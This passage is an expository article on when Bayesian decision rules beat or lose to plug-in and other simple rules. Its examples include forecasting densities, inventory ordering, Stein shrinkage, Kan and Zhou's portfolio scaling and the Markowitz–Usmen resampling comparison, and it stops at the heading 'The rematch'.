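John Aitchison showed in 1975 that the posterior predictive can beat the plug-in forecast even at a fixed true parameter value. *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006) states two of his results for Kullback–Leibler loss, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the forecast density.

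Under a proper prior, the posterior predictive has the lowest average loss, which is the main guarantee from the previous section applied to forecasts. The second result is stronger. For normal data with a known variance and an unknown mean, the flat-prior predictive dominates the plug-in forecast. In the example above, the risk functions are constant:

$$R_{\text{plug-in}}=\frac{1}{2n},\qquad R_{\text{predictive}}=\frac12\log\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

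| Observations | Plug-in risk | Predictive risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0477 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.005000 | 0.004975 | 0.5% |

The plug-in forecast is too narrow because it ignores the error in the sample mean. Kuboki warns that this can seriously understate the spread of future outcomes. Fumiyasu Komaki later found that, in a broader family of models, distributions outside the model can improve on plug-in forecasts. Corcuera and Giummole extended that large-sample result to other measures of distance between distributions.

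However, George and colleagues note that with three or more unknown means, a Bayesian forecast based on a different prior dominates the flat-prior predictive. The gain in Aitchison's example also depends on a score that rewards the right spread. If the goal is only to minimize squared error in predicting the next draw, both methods give the sample mean, so they tie.

### Simple updating in a changing world

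When there are only a few possible actions, a simple rule can also do well because its beliefs need only be good enough to pick the right one. *Linear Learning in Changing Environments* (Klumpp, 2005) simulates a person who guesses the next signal produced by a hidden state that occasionally changes. A correct guess earns one unit. A Bayesian guesser knows how often the state changes and how reliable the signals are, and updates by Bayes' formula. The simple rule moves its belief a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new signal.

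In one case with two states, the state switches with probability 5% each period and signals match it 75% of the time. With $\alpha=0.22$, the simple rule chooses differently from the Bayesian in only 2% of periods. With $\alpha=0.05$ it reacts too slowly and differs in 20%, and with $\alpha=0.45$ it overreacts and differs in 12.5%.

With the best values of $\alpha$, the simpler rule earned at least 99.8% of the Bayesian payoff across six two-state settings. The figure was 100.02% in one simulation, but this is due to chance, since no rule can beat the Bayesian on average here. When states change often enough relative to the noise in the signals, both rules follow the last signal and so make identical choices.

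Most of the remaining errors reduce the payoff only slightly. When signals are 75% reliable and the Bayesian gives one state a probability of 0.51, choosing the other lowers the average payoff by only 0.01 units. At a probability of 0.9, the same mistake would lower it by 0.4 units, but a well-tuned simple rule rarely makes it then. In a harder case with ten states, the simple rule chose differently from the Bayesian in about 9% of periods and still earned 98% of the Bayesian's gain over guessing. Klumpp helped the rule by using simulations to find the best $\alpha$ for each setting, but the exact value often matters little. In one setting, any value from 0.15 to 0.49 captured at least 90% of the gain over guessing.

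### Lopsided losses, rare events and curved models

Averaging matters more when errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other. Suppose a shop orders stock after observing four days of normally distributed demand, with a known standard deviation of 100 items. If running short costs nine times as much per item as having stock left over, the best order is the 90th percentile of demand. The shop would order 128 items above the sample mean under the plug-in rule and 143 above it under the Bayesian rule with a flat prior.

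The Bayesian order lowers the average cost by only about 1%. The saving is 3.5% if the cost ratio is 99 to 1, and 7% if it is 999 to 1. These savings are the same for every true mean, because the true mean doesn't affect the distribution of the error in predicting demand from the sample mean. So even with four observations, averaging saves much only if one kind of error costs far more than the other.

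The relative difference between the forecasts is largest in the tails. With ten observations, the probability that the next draw exceeds the sample mean by more than 3 is 0.13% under the plug-in forecast and 0.21% under the posterior predictive. The probability that it exceeds the sample mean by more than 5 is over three times as high under the posterior predictive as under the plug-in forecast.

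Acting on the mean outcome can go badly wrong when a rare event pulls the mean away from the typical outcome. In an example from another set of lecture notes, also called *Certainty equivalence*, the outcome is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%, so the mean is zero. The available actions are −1 and +1, and the loss is the distance between the action and the outcome. Both actions look equally good if judged by their distance from the mean, but the expected loss is 2.96 for +1 and 1 for −1.

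Which quantity is averaged can also matter. Doctors often use logistic regression, which adds up a patient's risk factors on the log-odds scale and converts the total to a probability along a curve. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) shows that the best treatment decision depends on the posterior mean of that probability. The usual plug-in prediction instead calculates a probability from the estimated coefficients, and the two probabilities differ because the conversion is curved.

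Suppose the plug-in risk is 10% and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, so the posterior mean risk is about 13%. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 12%, the Bayesian rule treats this patient and the plug-in rule does not. In small-to-medium samples, Sadatsafavi and Riley found that using the posterior mean improved clinical decisions about as much as a noticeably larger sample would have.

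### Choices that generate information

A fully Bayesian planner also considers how today's action will affect what they can learn tomorrow. This is hard to compute, so economists often use a shortcut called anticipated utility. The decision maker updates their beliefs by Bayes' formula each period but chooses as if those beliefs would never change again.

*Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making* (Cogley and Sargent, 2008) compares the anticipated-utility shortcut with the exact Bayesian rule when the probabilities of moving between economic states are unknown. It also tests a cruder approximation that treats those probabilities as known. In several examples where people save to smooth their consumption, anticipated utility comes closer to the Bayesian solution than the cruder approximation does. The cruder approximation also misrepresents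 the market price of risk, the extra return investors demand for bearing risk.

*Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) measures the value of deliberate experiments by a policymaker who is unsure which of two models is true. Planned inflation lowers unemployment in one model, but only unexpected inflation does in the other. Experimenting shortened the time needed to find the true model by about 10%, but it improved the policymaker's objective by at most about 0.000025, when the objective itself ranged from roughly −0.005 to −0.035.

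Experiments added little because random shocks and ordinary policy changes already revealed which model was right. Learning was also easy because there were only two models, both with known parameters. Experiments were worth more when the policymaker cared more about inflation and so varied it less. In one such case, average inflation over ten years was 44% higher without experimentation.

Experimentation matters much more when the only way to learn about an option is to try it. Suppose a doctor has 100 patients, an old drug that works 60% of the time, and a new drug whose success rate has a uniform prior. The new drug's expected success rate is 50%, so a doctor who ignores the value of learning always uses the old one and expects 60 successes. Giving the new drug to the first ten patients, and then using whichever drug looks better for the rest, raises the expected number of successes to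 about 65.

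## Can the Bayesian rule lose when the likelihood is right?

Yes, with a flat prior, the Bayesian rule can do worse than a simpler rule at every true parameter value, even when the likelihood is exactly right. This does not contradict the main guarantee, which requires a proper prior. These losses occur in ordinary applications because people often use a flat prior when they know little.

### Ordering stock when demand is exponential

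A shop orders perishable stock once a season. Each item costs 1 dollar and sells for 5, and the shop throws away leftovers. Demand follows an exponential distribution, so small values are the most common and very large ones occur occasionally. The shop does not know the mean $\theta$, but it has recorded demand in four past seasons, totaling $S$. Liyanage and Shanthikumar (2005), in *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, used this kind of problem to show that estimating the demand distribution before choosing the order can reduce profit.

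If the shop orders $q$ items, it sells either $q$ or the whole demand, whichever is smaller. For exponential demand the average of the smaller number is $\theta(1-e^{-q/\theta})$, so the expected profit in dollars is

$$5\theta\big(1-e^{-q/\theta}\big)-q$$

A shop that knew the mean would order $\theta\ln 5$, about 1.61 times the mean, and would earn $2.391\,\theta$.

Now suppose that the shop orders a fixed multiple of its total past demand, $q=zS$. The ratio $S/\theta$ has the same distribution whatever $\theta$ is, and the average of $e^{-zS/\theta}$ works out as $(1+z)^{-4}$. The average profit over possible records is therefore

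$$\theta\Big[5\big(1-(1+z)^{-4}\big)-4z\Big]$$

The bracket does not contain $\theta$, so a multiplier that beats another in one shop beats it in every shop, whatever the true mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1+z)^5=5$, so the best multiplier is about 0.380.

The plug-in rule estimates the mean as $S/4$ and orders $\ln 5$ times that, so $z$ is about 0.402. The usual flat prior for a quantity like $\theta$ is $1/\theta$, which is uniform over the logarithm of the mean. Under that prior, the posterior predictive probability that demand exceeds $q$ is $(1+q/S)^{-4}$. The Bayesian rule sets this probability equal to the ratio of cost to price, one fifth, so $(1+z)^4=5$ and $z$ is about 0.495.

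| Rule | Order, as a multiple of average past demand | Average profit, as a multiple of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best multiplier | 1.52 | 2.101 |
| Plug-in | 1.61 | 2.098 |
| Bayesian, prior $1/\theta$ | 1.98 | 2.019 |
| Bayesian, constant prior | 2.84 | 1.575 |

The Bayesian shop with the prior $1/\theta$ earns almost 4% less than the plug-in shop at every true mean. With a prior that is constant in $\theta$, it does much worse. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but the profits they lead to differ by more than a fifth. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) notes that the prior can strongly influence the order when there are few data.

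The Bayesian shop also overestimates its profit. Under the prior $1/\theta$, its posterior expected profit averages $2.69\,\theta$ over possible records, which is more than a shop that knew the true mean could earn.

With only one past season of data, the Bayesian rule orders four times that season's demand and earns exactly zero on average, while the plug-in rule earns $1.47\,\theta$ and the best multiplier $1.53\,\theta$. After twenty seasons the gap is almost gone, with the Bayesian rule earning $2.324\,\theta$ and the other two about $2.327\,\theta$.

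The ranking of the plug-in and Bayesian rules also depends on the price. Large orders make sense when running short is very expensive. With four past seasons, the Bayesian rule overtakes the plug-in rule once the price exceeds about 180 times the cost, though the best multiplier still beats both.

### Why the scale of the loss matters

*Technical note* (Lu, Shanthikumar and Shen, 2015) attributes the plug-in rule's weakness to the separation of estimation from optimisation. That separation can't explain the Bayesian rule's weakness, because the Bayesian rule averages profit over the whole posterior before it chooses an order.

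The Bayesian rule loses here because of its prior, and a different prior fixes this. Under $1/\theta^2$, the predictive probability that demand exceeds $q$ becomes $(1+q/S)^{-5}$. Setting this to one fifth, with $z=q/S$, gives $(1+z)^5=5$. The solution is the best multiplier, so the winning rule is also Bayesian. *Solving operational statistics via a Bayesian analysis* (Chu, Shanthikumar and Shen, 2008) uses Bayesian methods to find the best rule of this kind, a problem earlier work had left open. *Inventory Policy with Parametric Demand* (Ramamurthy, Shanthikumar and Shen, 2012) describes the aim as maximising expected profit uniformly over all parameter values.

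Why should $1/\theta^2$ work when $1/\theta$ is the standard choice? Expected profit has the form $\theta\,g(q/\theta)$, where $g$ depends only on how large the order is relative to the mean. A shop that counts dollars under the prior $1/\theta^2$ maximises

$$\int \theta\,g(q/\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)\,\frac{1}{\theta^2}\,d\theta=\int g(q/\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)\,\frac{1}{\theta}\,d\theta$$

The right-hand side is the problem of a shop that uses the prior $1/\theta$ but measures profit relative to the mean. Both shops place the same order. A shop that combines the prior $1/\theta$ with profit in dollars orders too much, because it gives extra weight to large values of $\theta$, where more dollars are at stake.

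A theorem that Eaton published in 1989 generalizes this. In a location problem, changing the parameter shifts all the data by the same amount, and an equivariant rule shifts its answer along with the data. As *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) reports the theorem, the best equivariant rule in such a problem is the Bayesian rule under a flat prior. Taking logarithms turns the exponential shop into a location problem, since multiplying the mean by ten then adds a constant to every observation. But the loss must also depend only on the gap between the action and the parameter, and profit in dollars does not meet this condition on the logarithmic scale.

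In the previous section's shop example, demand was normally distributed with a known spread, and costs depended only on the difference between the order and demand. The flat prior was therefore right for that problem, so the Bayesian order beat the plug-in order at every true mean.

According to Gautam's *Using Operational Data Analytics for Planning Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a single multiplier is best for every value of the scale if multiplying both the decision and the outcome by some factor multiplies the cost by the same factor. In one example, a customer in a virtual queue watches the first seven people being served and has to decide when to come back, with fifty still ahead. Over 5,000 simulated queues in which only the scale of the waiting times was unknown, the average cost was 938 for a plug-in rule, 866 for the best multiplier and 355 for a Bayesian rule, compared with 330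 under full knowledge.

Gautam does not state the prior behind the Bayesian figure, but it cannot have been flat. A standard flat-prior rule also multiplies the estimate by a constant, so its cost could not have been much below 866. When the shape of the distribution was also unknown, the Bayesian rule's cost rose to 1,301, while the costs of the other two rules hardly changed.

Prior knowledge can raise the shop's profit too. Suppose mean demand varies across shops with an average and standard deviation of 100, following an inverse-gamma distribution, a skewed curve that combines easily with exponential data. A Bayesian shop that uses this distribution as its prior orders about $0.258\,(S+200)$ and earns 219 dollars a season on average, compared with 210 for the best multiplier. In a shop with a mean demand of 1,000, however, the Bayesian rule earns 2,021 dollars and the best multiplier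 earns 2,101. The rule with the informed prior earns more on average than the best multiplier but less in unusual shops, as the guarantee allows, whereas the rule with the prior $1/\theta$ earns less in every shop.

### Stein's result

A different flat prior solved the problem in the shop example, but when there are many unknown means, the most natural flat prior fails even under ordinary squared error loss.

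Suppose there are $N$ unknown means and one observation of each, normally distributed around it with a variance of 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. Under a prior that is flat in every mean, the posterior mean is just the vector of observations $X$, and its risk is $N$ wherever the true means lie. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that this estimate is inadmissible when $N$ is three or more. In 1961, Willard James and Stein published an explicit rule that dominates it:

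$$\hat\mu=\Big(1-\frac{N-2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}\Big)X,\qquad \text{risk}=N-(N-2)^2\,E\Big[\frac{1}{\lVert X\rVert^2}\Big]$$

Here $\lVert X\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared observations. The rule shrinks all the observations towards zero by the same proportion. The second formula is always below $N$ because the subtracted term is positive.

With ten means, the flat-prior estimate has a risk of 10. The James–Stein estimate has a risk of 2 if all the true means are zero, and about 6.2 if each is 1. Its risk approaches 10 as the true means move far from zero. Shrinking towards any other fixed point gives the same guarantee, but the gain is large only if that point is near the truth.

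This happens because noise lengthens the observed vector, so that $\lVert X\rVert^2$ exceeds the true sum of squares by $N$ on average. Subtracting $N$ would correct this, but the posterior expectation of the true sum of squares under a flat prior adds $N$ instead, giving $\lVert X\rVert^2+N$.

The error comes from the flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal volumes. In $N$ dimensions, the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the centre grows like $r^{N-1}$. With ten means, a shell at distance 10 gets a billion times as much weight as an equally thin one at distance 1. So a prior that looks uninformative about each mean separately strongly favours large values for the means taken together.

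Shrinkage dominates only in total error, so it can make the estimate of one unusual mean worse. The result is an argument against the flat prior, not against averaging over a posterior. William Strawderman showed in 1971 that, with five or more means, some proper priors also lead to Bayesian estimates that dominate the flat-prior estimate.

### Kan and Zhou's portfolios

Investing raises the same difficulty with money at stake. An investor divides wealth between cash and $N$ risky assets. Each month, the assets' returns in excess of cash come from a normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each return varies and how the returns move together. A portfolio with weights $w$ is worth

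$$U(w)=w'\mu-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,w'\Sigma w$$

to the investor, where $\gamma$ measures aversion to risk. This number is a certainty equivalent, the sure monthly return above cash that the investor would value as much as the portfolio.

If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were known, the best weights would be $\Sigma^{-1}\mu/\gamma$ and would be worth $h^2/2\gamma$. Here $h$ is the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio (its average excess return divided by its standard deviation), and $h^2=\mu'\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In practice the investor has $T$ months of past returns, with sample means $\hat\mu$ and sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$.

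Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, compared several rules of the form

$$\hat w=\frac{c}{\gamma}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu$$

All of them hold the risky assets in the same proportions and differ only in the scale $c$. The plug-in rule has $c=1$. The Bayesian rule with the standard flat prior, which is proportional to $|\Sigma|^{-(N+1)/2}$, has

$$c=\frac{T-N-2}{T+1}$$

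The posterior predictive is centred on the sample means, but its covariance matrix is $\hat\Sigma$ scaled up by $(T+1)/(T-N-2)$. With 10 assets and 120 months, uncertainty about the parameters raises every variance by 12%, and the investor buys correspondingly less of the risky assets.

Earlier simulations had suggested that the Bayesian portfolio does better than the plug-in portfolio. Kan and Zhou proved it, and then proved that another rule does better still, at every $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. They did this by working out the average certainty equivalent over all the return histories that the investor might have observed:

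$$f(c)=\frac{c\,h^2}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{T}{T-N-2}-\frac{c^2}{2\gamma}\Big(h^2+\frac{N}{T}\Big)\frac{T^2(T-2)}{(T-N-1)(T-N-2)(T-N-4)}$$

The formula holds when $T$ exceeds $N+4$. The first term is the average return and the second is the penalty for risk. The $N/T$ in the second term comes from errors in the sample means, which lead the investor to take risks that earn nothing. The other fractions in $T$ and $N$ come from errors in the sample covariances.

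As a function of $c$, this is a parabola that opens downwards. Its peak is at

$$c^*=\frac{(T-N-1)(T-N-4)}{T(T-2)}\cdot\frac{h^2}{h^2+N/T}$$

Nobody can use $c^*$ directly, because it depends on the unknown $h$. But the second fraction is always less than 1. Dropping it leaves a scale, $c_3=(T-N-1)(T-N-4)/\big(T(T-2)\big)$, that requires no knowledge of the parameters and is larger than $c^*$ whatever the true Sharpe ratio. Simple algebra also shows that

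$$c^*<c_3<\frac{T-N-2}{T+1}<1$$

A downward parabola falls everywhere to the right of its peak, so $c_3$ beats the Bayesian scale, and the Bayesian scale beats the plug-in scale, for every $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Kan and Zhou proved the second comparison by subtracting one rule's formula from the other's, but the parabola gives both results at once. The rescaled rule needs no prior. Its scale would be the best if the Sharpe ratio were infinite, so that errors in the means no longer mattered, and even then it puts less into the risky assets than the Bayesian rule does.

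For 10 assets, 120 months of data and a risk aversion of 3, the formula gives the following average certainty equivalents, in per cent a month, at two values of the true monthly Sharpe ratio.

| Rule | Scale $c$ | Sharpe ratio 0.2 | Sharpe ratio 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.000 | −1.32 | +0.40 |
| Plug-in, corrected for bias | 0.900 | −0.93 | +0.86 |
| Flat-prior Bayesian | 0.893 | −0.91 | +0.89 |
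| Kan and Zhou's rescaling | 0.816 | −0.65 | +1.16 |
| Cash only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best scaling (needs the true $h$) | 0.265 or 0.537 | +0.20 | +1.59 |
| Means and covariances known | – | +0.67 | +2.67 |

At a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, an investor who ignores the data and holds cash does better than the plug-in, Bayesian and rescaled investors. Any scale above 0.53 does worse than cash at that ratio. Kan and Zhou calculate that the rescaled rule needs 250 months of data to match cash, and the plug-in rule 296. The same formula gives 271 months, or more than 22 years, for the Bayesian rule. Cash does not dominate the Bayesian rule, which does better if the true Sharpe ratio is 0.4.

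Most of the Bayesian rule's improvement on the plug-in rule comes from correcting a bias and has little to do with averaging over a posterior. The inverse of the sample covariance matrix is too large on average, which makes the plug-in positions too large. The rule in the second row of the table corrects only this bias and captures nearly all of the improvement. Avramov and Zhou (2009), in *Bayesian Portfolio Analysis*, note that the Bayesian weights differ from the bias-corrected ones only by a factor of $T/(T+1)$, a negligible difference in any practical sample.

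The Bayesian investor also does far worse than they expect, even though the likelihood is exactly right. When the true Sharpe ratio is 0.2, the posterior expected utility of the chosen portfolio averages about 2.04% a month over possible histories, but the investor actually gets −0.91%. Someone who knew the true parameters would get 0.67%.

Better rules exist outside this family. Kan and Zhou added a third fund, the portfolio with the lowest sample variance. Holding some of it helps because its estimation errors differ from those of the main risky portfolio. Kan and Zhou also examined Philippe Jorion's 1986 rule, which applies Stein's idea by shrinking the estimated means towards a common value. In their simulations, Jorion's rule outperformed the flat-prior Bayesian rule, and a version of the three-fund rule outperformed Jorion's.

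### What the flat prior implies about the Sharpe ratio

A Bayesian can reply that no sensible investor believes the flat prior. *A Sharpe Ratio Neutral Prior for Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (Croessmann, 2016) makes this reply precise by deriving what the flat prior implies about the best achievable Sharpe ratio $h$.

Since the flat prior is improper, Croessmann starts from a proper one and takes a limit. Given $\Sigma$, let the means have a normal prior centred on zero with covariance matrix $\Sigma/\kappa$. After rescaling by $\Sigma$, the means are $N$ independent normal quantities, each with a variance of $1/\kappa$, and $h$ is the length of the vector they form. Its density is proportional to

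$$h^{N-1}\,e^{-\kappa h^2/2}$$

As $\kappa$ shrinks to zero, the prior approaches the flat one and the density approaches $h^{N-1}$, the same growth with distance that caused the trouble in Stein's problem.

For 10 assets, the prior makes a monthly Sharpe ratio of 1.0 a billion times as likely as one of 0.1, because $1.0^9 / 0.1^9 = 10^9$. A monthly ratio of 1.0 is about 3.5 a year, far higher than an investor in ordinary shares could reasonably hope for. In Croessmann's economic interpretation, the prior treats average returns and covariances as unrelated, so it assigns very low probability to a world in which high returns are mainly a reward for bearing risks that many assets share. Without that link between returns and shared risk, combining more assets can raise the Sharpe ratio without limit.

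Realistic amounts of data do not remove this problem. Croessmann simulated returns driven by one common factor, with a true achievable monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.14. With 10 or more assets, the flat-prior posterior assigned almost no probability to values near the truth, even after 30 years of monthly data. With 50 assets and 10 years of data, the flat-prior portfolio had an average estimated Sharpe ratio of 0.87 but achieved 0.017.

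Croessmann then rewrote the model so that one parameter is an upper bound on the achievable Sharpe ratio, and put a flat prior on that parameter. In the same case of 50 assets and 10 years, the new prior gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.1426, almost the maximum, and equal weighting gave 0.1419. With 10 assets, the new prior gave 0.124, compared with 0.051 for the old prior and 0.134 for equal weighting.

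These simulations suit equal weighting, which is close to optimal when one factor drives all the returns. In a second set of simulations with three factors, Croessmann's prior beat equal weights on average given 30 or 100 years of data, but fell slightly behind given 10 years. It beat the old prior in every case.

Croessmann's improvement comes from a prior that changes the proportions in which the investor holds the assets, whereas Kan and Zhou's comes from multiplying every risky position by the same positive number. Such rescaling leaves a portfolio's Sharpe ratio unchanged, so the plug-in rule, the flat-prior Bayesian rule and Kan and Zhou's rule all have the same Sharpe ratio. However, Croessmann's evidence comes from simulations of two kinds of market and tests on two sets of historical share returns, while Kan and Zhou's result is a proof that covers every $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

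The formula for $c^*$ also supports the Bayesian reply. If the investor knows the covariances, the best scale is the formula's second fraction, $h^2/(h^2+N/T)$. A Bayesian who also knows the covariances, and who uses the normal prior above with $\kappa=N/h^2$ so that the average squared Sharpe ratio is $h^2$, multiplies the sample means by $T/(T+\kappa)$. This is the same number, about 0.32 at a Sharpe ratio of 0.2. The "infeasible" rule is therefore the Bayesian rule under a prior that assumes a realistic Sharpe ratio.

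Even rough prior knowledge helps. Kan and Zhou show that an investor who is sure that $h$ lies below some bound can do better than with $c_3$ by using the bound in place of $h$ in the formula for $c^*$. In the example with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.2, a bound of 1.0 raises the average certainty equivalent from −0.65% to −0.47%. A bound of 0.3, or about 1.0 annualized, raises it to +0.13%, which beats cash. *Topics in Modeling Uncertainty with Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, develops a similar compromise for portfolios with unknown mean returns by extending the method from the stock-ordering problem. The extended method uses prior information and still guarantees an improvement on the classical solution over a chosen set of parameter values.

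The reply shows that the Bayesian rule itself is not at fault, but it also implies that a Bayesian investor cannot use a default prior and count on averaging to deal with uncertainty. The investor has to form a view about the quantity that determines profits, and check what the prior implies about that quantity rather than about each parameter separately. Avramov and Zhou reach a similar conclusion, arguing that Bayesian portfolio choice has advantages only with informative priors.

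### Estimating the prior from many similar problems

A decision maker who faces many similar problems at once can use the data to form an informative prior. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2026) studies a government that can raise or lower spending on many policies, such as job training and food assistance. For each policy, a study has produced noisy estimates of the benefit to recipients and the net cost to the budget.

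Moon considers only small changes in spending, because studies rarely provide much evidence about large ones. The total effect on welfare is then linear in the policies' benefits and costs, so the planner needs only their posterior means, which is certainty equivalence again. Those means depend on the prior. If the estimates are normal with known covariances, a flat prior gives posterior means equal to the raw estimates, so the flat-prior Bayesian planner and the plug-in planner make identical choices. An ideal planner would know the distribution from which the true benefits and costs came and would use it as the prior. Moon's planner uses empirical Bayes to estimate that distribution from all the studies together.

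Suppose, for example, that the true effects of policies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One policy has an estimated effect of 3 with a standard error of 3, and another has an estimated effect of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. The plug-in planner prefers the first. The posterior means are 0.3 and 1.2, so the ideal planner prefers the second.

The plug-in planner can fall short of the ideal planner even when there are many policies. Suppose half the policies on a long list have estimates with a standard error of 3 and the other half 0.5, and the planner can choose any set of spending changes whose squares add up to a fixed total. The plug-in planner achieves only about 63% of the ideal planner's gain, however long the list is, because it bases too much of its spending on large estimates from imprecise studies. Moon proves that such a gap can persist as the number of policies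 grows if the individual studies do not become more precise. The planner with the estimated prior gets arbitrarily close to the ideal one as the number of policies grows.

Moon applied the method to 127 policies. With the estimated prior, the recommended changes had positive estimated effects on welfare under several versions of the planner's problem, whereas the plug-in rule's recommended changes had negative estimated effects.

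The method depends on the policies being comparable. Policies aimed at children, for example, tend to have higher returns than policies aimed at adults, so Moon lets the prior vary with the type of policy and assumes that the types are the right ones. Moon also assumes that the true effects are independent across policies once the type is known. The planner still plugs in the estimated prior as if it were exact. The resulting error shrinks as the number of policies grows, but it can distort the odds even with thousands of units, as in the comparison of two census tracts in the previous section.

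The benefit is also an average over the whole list, as in Stein's result, so a policy with unusual effects may be worse off. *Transfer Learning, Cross Learning and Co-Learning with Operational Data* (Feng, Li and Shanthikumar, 2026) raises this objection to existing ways of pooling data across stock-ordering problems. Those methods aim to improve the total result across shops and can leave individual shops with poor orders. The paper proposes methods that use the other shops' data to improve each shop's own decision. An investor choosing one portfolio from one market's history has no such collection of similar problems, so the prior has to come from somewhere else.

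## What happened when Bayesian and resampling investors competed?

Kan and Zhou's dominance proof applies to investors who can borrow freely and sell short, which means selling assets they do not own. Many funds cannot do either. In 2003 Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, and Nilufer Usmen compared the flat-prior Bayesian rule with resampling, a simpler method that Richard Michaud had proposed. Their study, *Resampled Frontiers vs Diffuse Bayes*, used a simulated game without short selling. Resampling won, which surprised them. Frahm (2014), in *A Theoretical Foundation of Portfolio Resampling*, reports that they called the results "something of a crisis for the theoretical foundations of portfolio theory".

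### The 2003 game

*When Michaud Optimization Fails* (Michaud and Esch, 2017) describes a game run by a simulated referee. The referee started with 18 years of monthly returns (1978–1995) on eight asset classes: two bond indices and the share indices of six countries. From these data it simulated ten sets of means, standard deviations and correlations, each of which served as a "truth".

The referee then generated 100 return histories for each truth. The two players saw each history but not the truth behind it, and each chose portfolios for three investors with low, medium and high risk aversion. The referee calculated each portfolio's expected utility under the truth and averaged it over the 100 histories. It also recorded the utility the players themselves expected.

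In *Resampled Efficiency™ vs. Bayes* (Michaud and Michaud, 2004), resampling had the higher average utility in all 30 comparisons (ten truths for each of three investors), by an average of 57 basis points (0.57 of a percentage point). Richard and Robert Michaud hold the patent on resampling, and their firm, New Frontier Advisors, sells it. The 30 wins are also weaker evidence than 30 independent wins would be, because the three investors shared the same ten truths and histories.

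### How resampling works

Frahm sets out the procedure:

1. Estimate the means and covariances from the observed history.
2. Treat the estimates as the truth and simulate a new history of the same length.
3. Estimate the means and covariances again from the simulated history. Use them to calculate 101 efficient portfolios, from the least risky to the one with the highest estimated return, evenly spaced by risk.
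4. Do this 500 times and average the portfolios of equal rank, so that the 500 least risky ones form one average, and so on.
5. Choose whichever of the 101 averages has the highest utility under the original estimates.

A simpler version fixes the investor's objective, finds the best portfolio for each simulated history and averages the results. Lai, Xing and Chen (2011), in *Mean–Variance Portfolio Optimization When Means and Covariances Are Unknown*, write resampling as an average of this kind. With $U(w,\theta)$ as the utility of portfolio $w$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and $\hat\theta_b$ as the estimate from simulated history $b$, the two players choose

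$$w_{\text{Bayes}}=\arg\max_w\int U(w,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta,\qquad w_{\text{resampled}}=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\arg\max_w U(w,\hat\theta_b)$$

Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2011) write in *Parameter Uncertainty in Asset Allocation* that resampling "maximizes and then averages instead of maximizing an average". The Bayesian portfolio maximizes posterior expected utility by definition, but the resampled portfolio can still have higher utility under the parameters the referee treats as true.

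### Why averaging portfolios can help

If an investor wants the highest possible return, whatever the risk, and cannot sell short, ordinary optimisation puts everything into the asset with the highest estimated mean. Herold and Maurer (2006), in *Portfolio Choice and Estimation Risk*, point out that different assets have the highest mean in different simulated histories, so the resampled portfolio holds several of them.

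Suppose an investor with a risk aversion of 2 splits all their wealth between two shares. The shares' monthly returns are independent, with a known standard deviation of 5%. If the first share's mean return is $d$ percentage points a month higher, the best fraction to put in it is $\tfrac12+d$, or 0 if that is negative and 1 if it is above 1. After 200 months of data, the estimate of $d$ has a standard error of 0.5.

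If the observed difference is 0.5, the flat-prior Bayesian puts almost everything into the first share. The resampling investor puts in about 80%, because half of the simulated histories show a smaller difference and lead to a smaller holding, but no history can lead to a holding above 100%.

The following table gives the average loss compared with knowing $d$, in hundredths of a percentage point a month. The last column is for a Bayesian whose prior for $d$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

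| True difference $d$ | Flat-prior Bayesian | Resampling | Bayesian who expects similar means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Resampling nearly halves the loss when the shares are equally good and doubles it when one is much better. Its losses are close to those of the Bayesian with the informative prior, although the resampling investor never states a prior.

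Frahm explains the gain by splitting the expected loss into a bias, which depends on how far the average portfolio is from the best one, and a variance, which depends on how much the portfolio changes between histories. Resampling helps when it lowers the variance by more than it raises the bias. When $d=0$, neither the flat-prior Bayesian nor the resampling investor is biased in this example, so the whole gain comes from lower variance. When $d=1$, resampling leaves too much money in the worse share.

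The ban on short selling is essential here. Without it, and with known covariances, the best weights are a linear function of the means, so averaging over simulated histories gives back the plug-in portfolio, as Frahm shows. If the covariances are also unknown, resampling does harm. In Kan and Zhou's setting with 10 assets and 120 months, it would make every risky position about 11% larger on average, and the plug-in positions are already too large.

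### How little the flat prior changes

As the previous section showed, the flat prior keeps the sample means and only scales up the covariance matrix, by about 5% for eight assets and 216 months. A flat-prior Bayesian who calculates exactly therefore behaves like a plug-in investor who is about 5% more risk-averse. The game was meant to compare Bayesian inference with resampling, but with a prior like this it should have been very close to comparing ordinary optimisation with resampling.

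The prior was also unrealistic. It treated very different means as equally likely, whereas the referee's truths all came from one set of historical data and so were fairly close together. Frahm reports that Markowitz and Usmen themselves noted that their uniform prior for the means was economically implausible.

### The rematch

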